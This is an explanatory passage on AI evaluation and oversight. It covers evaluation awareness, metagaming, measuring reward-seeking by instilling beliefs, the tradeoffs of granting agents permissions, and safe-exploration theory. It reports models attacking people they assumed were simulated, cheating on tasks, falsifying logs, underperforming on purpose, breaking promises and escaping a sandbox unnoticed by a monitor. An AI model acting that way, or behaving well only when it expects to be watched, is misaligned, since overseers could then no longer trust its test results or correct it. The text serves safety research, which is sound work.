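The model's behaviour is also hard to interpret. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, and they recommend treating bad behaviour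 as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. A model's suspicion that it is being tested therefore weakens good behaviour as evidence of alignment much more than it weakens bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment.

### Evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) credits the term to Needham and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

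More recently, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reports that in one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Technology) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought (*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026).

An overseer should not treat the 96% as the share of results to discard, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and then reject the idea, or accept it and behave as it would have anyway. The figure would also matter less if the model were equally suspicious during ordinary work, because it might then behave similarly in tests and in use.

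Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how OpenAI's agents responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks in tests and in real use. All six models they studied did worse in the tests than in comparable situations in production, so these tests made the models look less safe than they were. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose and telling it a false one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and production was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. Test results may therefore depend more on what a model believes the test rewards than on whether it recognises the test.

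A small experiment on a newer model found a larger effect. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes adding a line to a task that tempted models to cheat, telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The line may have worked because it hints at the test's purpose, which would fit Hsu and Arnesen's result. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and they come from a single artificial task. But Fable 5.2 also exploited weaknesses in a programming benchmark that nobody had designed as a trap, so its low cheating rate on obvious traps may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

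Developers can also build tests from real use. *predicting llm safety before release by simulating deployment*, from OpenAI, starts with conversations from a recent deployment, removes identifying details, and lets the new model continue them from a fixed beginning. The model then has fewer clues that it is being tested. The method works best for situations that users have already brought to an earlier model. It is less suited to finding out what an agent would do with a permission no agent has had before.

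Tests of ability depend less on whether the model is trying to look good. In one experiment, UK AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach) while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

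The institute also measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing down any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous maximum of about six minutes. An overseer can learn from such results what a model could hide, but not how often it would try. The results could still understate the ability if a model refused or deliberately performed poorly.

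### How corrections can spoil later tests

When a model fails a test, developers usually train it to behave better, then repeat the test or run a similar one. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models against scheming, meaning the hidden pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. Covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, became less common, but the models also recognised more often that they were being tested.

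Those two changes are hard to separate. Suppose a model acts covertly in 10% of the tests it does not recognise and in none of those it does. If training raises its rate of recognition from 20% to 60%, the observed rate of covert actions falls from 8% to 4%, even though the model is no less inclined to act covertly. Real training may well change both recognition and inclination, and an overseer who sees only the overall rate cannot tell how much each contributed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) notes that the anti-scheming training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training.

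Evaluation awareness can also grow without safety training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studied part of the reinforcement learning that made o3 more capable, before any safety or alignment training. On alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training included no alignment tests. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

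Schoen and Nitishinskaya use *metagaming* for the wider habit of reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the scenario. Metagaming increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, since on one test metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. The incentives did seem to matter. In one test, several measures of awareness rose during training when the model learned that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, but not when a low score would block it.

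OpenAI then compared the model at the end of this stage with the o3 it released, which had also gone through alignment training. The results differed between tests:

- On a test of whether the model would falsify logs, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% and metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7%.
- On a test of deliberate underperformance, misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8% and metagaming from 23.5% to 54.5%.
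- On an impossible coding task, metagaming hardly changed, going from 62.1% to 58.3%.

The result on falsified logs looks like a success, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act honestly for good reasons or had learned to stop writing about the graders it was still trying to satisfy.

They also describe how repeated correction could select for metagaming. When developers catch misbehaviour in deployment, they turn it into a new test and improve the model until it passes. A model that behaves well only where it expects to be monitored will keep passing, because every test comes from a situation that was monitored.

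### Measuring a model by changing its beliefs

The July 2026 method from OpenAI and Apollo Research tests for *reward-seeking*, the tendency to act on beliefs about what a grader rewards. In training, a model that does what users want and a model that does what the grader rewards give the same answers as long as the grader rewards what users want. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues change what the model believes about the grader and measure whether its behaviour changes too. The method can therefore be used on models that are aware of graders.

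To give a model a new belief, the researchers train it on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers, written as if the belief were true. They don't state the belief in the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve it or treat it as a trap. In some transcripts, models sided with users or developers because they thought a tester would want that, so a reward-seeker could pass a test that used the prompt. The documents describe what each party prefers but never show an AI acting on those preferences, since the model might then copy the behaviour.

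Their simplest experiments use choices that have no right answer, such as whether to build a list in Python with a compact expression called a list comprehension or with an explicit loop. They make two copies of a model. One learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learns the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions if the grader prefers them) − (rate of comprehensions if users prefer them)

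A model that ignores both parties and writes comprehensions 70% of the time out of habit does so in both copies, so its gap is zero. A model that always obeys the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always obeys users has a gap of −100.

The grader's and users' preferences have to change together. In early trials, the researchers described only one party at a time, and the models drew conclusions about the others. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that a fictional EU law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and so adopted comprehensions. A model that wants to please users could make the same kind of inference from a grader's preference. Stating in the documents that users want the opposite rules out this explanation.

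The researchers tested the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks the gaps consistently favoured the party each had learned to please. The average grader gap was 86 points in a version trained to hack its rewards and 33 in the original model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, reports that the gap changed far less in a second model, on which the reward-hacking training had less effect.

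They then tested versions of o3 saved during the capability training described above. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but it couldn't finish the task without it. The documents stated either that the grader rewards finishing at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Promise broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap | Ratio of the odds |
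|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 68 |

The odds are the chance of breaking the promise divided by the chance of keeping it. Højmark and colleagues use the logarithm of the odds to compare coding habits, because a rate already close to 0% or 100% can't move much further. By either measure, the late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted.

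The absolute rates are less reliable than the gap. The early version broke its promise much less often after reading either set of documents than before, probably because both sets drew attention to honesty. The tested versions also had no safety training, so the results do not show how the released o3 would behave.

In this method, the overseer probes a model by intervening on copies of it. The overseer trains the copies, observes them and can then discard them, so the original remains as easy to monitor as before. Testing the original in a risky situation could make it harder to monitor. But training copies requires access to the model's parameters, which most outside testers lack, and each copy must be trained on about 20 million tokens.

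A large gap is better evidence than a small one, because in some environments the models seldom recalled the beliefs they had learned, and a reward-seeker can't act on a belief it doesn't recall. The researchers also could not rule out that some other difference between the sets of documents favoured one party. If developers trained models to have a small gap, they would face the same problem as with any other monitor used in training.

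### Deciding whether to grant a freedom

All of these tests take place where failure does limited harm. In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers situations in which an AI could cause a catastrophe if it chose to. Checking that it will choose well there would risk the catastrophe, so the overseer has to predict its behaviour from safer situations and can't try again after a failure. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes".

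The problem arises only if safety depends on the AI's motives. If other safeguards make the catastrophe impossible, the overseer can test freely. Carlsmith also sees some hope for such predictions. People can be confident that a close friend would not kill them, even if the friend has never had the chance, and the moon landing succeeded although engineers couldn't rehearse the whole mission. The AI also needs to behave well only in the dangerous situations it will actually meet. But AI systems are opaque, testers may misjudge complicated behaviour, and a model may try to mislead them. More capable models can also be tested safely in fewer situations.

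A calculation shows how much the decision can depend on the quality of a safe test. Suppose the coding agent could have permission to change a live payment system without approval. This would be worth 24 if the agent used it well, but there is a 1% chance that the agent would misuse it and cause an irreversible loss of 5,000. Granting the permission immediately is worth

0.99 × 24 − 0.01 × 5,000 = −26.2

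Refusing is worth 0. It also leaves the overseer's belief at 1%, which is the turn-off problem of the cautious controller. Now suppose the overseer can first test the agent on a simulated payment system at a price of 1. The test catches a share d of the agents that would misuse the permission, and never fails a good one. Granting the permission only after a pass is worth

0.99 × 24 − 0.01 × (1 − d) × 5,000 − 1

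If d is 80%, this value is 12.8, so the overseer should test the agent and grant the permission if it passes. If half of the bad agents that would have failed recognise the test and behave well, d falls to 40% and the value becomes −7.2. The overseer should then refuse the permission without testing. The best choice switches from testing to refusal when d falls below about 54%. Evaluation awareness can therefore make refusal the best choice even when 99% of agents would have used the permission well.

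A staged release helps most when harm grows with the number of users. If an agent gives bad advice, releasing it to 1% of users limits the damage to about 1% of what a full release would cause, and still provides evidence. If a single agent could delete the only copy of a database, a small release makes the deletion less likely during the trial but doesn't reduce the harm if it happens. An overseer can sometimes make the loss reversible first, for instance by backing up the database, which greatly reduces the harm the trial could do.

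### Why thorough exploration is dangerous

An agent that learns by trial and error faces a similar choice. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, dropped this assumption and asked what happens to an agent that explores enough to guarantee that it will eventually act as well as possible.

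An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best available from its current situation. This requirement is weak in one respect, because an agent that has fallen into a trap meets it by doing as well as possible there. But the agent must meet it in every such environment, however far-fetched.

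According to the theorem, with probability 1, any given event, such as the agent's destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning roughly that the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer cause its own destruction incapacitated, because in the real world it would have to lose a great many abilities first.

The proof has two steps. Suppose the agent has tried some course of action a hundred times and never tries it again. There is a possible environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in which the hundred-and-first attempt would lead to the maximum reward forever. The agent would miss this reward, so it would not be optimal in that environment. It therefore has to keep trying everything, infinitely often. If one of those courses of action has at least a probability ε of destroying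 it each time, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 1%, this is 37% after 100 attempts and about 0.004% after 1,000.

The theorem assumes that the true environment never offers nearly maximal reward forever, since an agent that found such reward could stop exploring. It also concerns an infinite future, so it does not predict when the destruction would happen. A similar result holds for agents that only have to be optimal on average over time.

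For overseers, the theorem's crucial assumption is that the agent can't rule out any computable environment in advance. An overseer who knows that deleting a database won't lead to eternal rewards doesn't need to keep testing that action. The theorem shows that a guarantee of eventually finding the best policy in every environment is too much to ask when some mistakes are permanent.

A Bayesian agent can decide that it has explored enough. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always pays 0.5. The other either always pays 0 or switches permanently from 0 to 1 at some unknown time. The agent starts with a 50% belief that the second action never pays, and it discounts rewards by 10% per step. Trying the second action once, at the start, gives a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, its belief that the action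 never pays rises to about 99%. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent should stop. It may miss a large reward, but the risk is reasonable given what it knows.

### Asking for help

Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent, called Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee usually takes the action that seems best according to its beliefs, but it sometimes lets the mentor choose, and does so more often when it expects to learn more from the result. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the long run, Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that its probability of deferring to the mentor approaches zero. In a simulation with a weak mentor, where some mistakes were irreversible, Mentee outperformed both its mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

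These guarantees depend on the true environment and the mentor's actual way of choosing being among those Mentee considers possible, and on Mentee giving little weight to the distant future. Deferring is safe only if the mentor can be trusted not to cause the harm the overseer fears. The results also describe the long run, so they do not rule out a serious mistake early on, when Mentee acts on beliefs that are still poor.

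Cohen and colleagues compare this with earlier work by Kosoy, in which the agent takes an action in a given state only if it has seen the mentor do so. The agent's total shortfall from the best policy is finite if the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action. But Kosoy's result applies only when there are finitely many states and the agent can fully observe them. In a world where no situation repeats exactly, an agent following this rule could never act alone.

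It matters whether the human chooses actions or only vetoes them. Cohen and colleagues think a veto is better if the human can recognise dangerous actions as they arise, because it interferes less with an agent that is doing well. But a person may avoid a dangerous series of actions only because it is too complicated or unfamiliar to occur to them, and still fail to recognise the danger when an agent proposes it. For example, a programmer who approves the coding agent's changes one at a time has to notice any harmful change. If the programmer instead takes over in unfamiliar situations, they only have to work as usual, but this takes more of their time and the agent must be able to tell which situations are unfamiliar.
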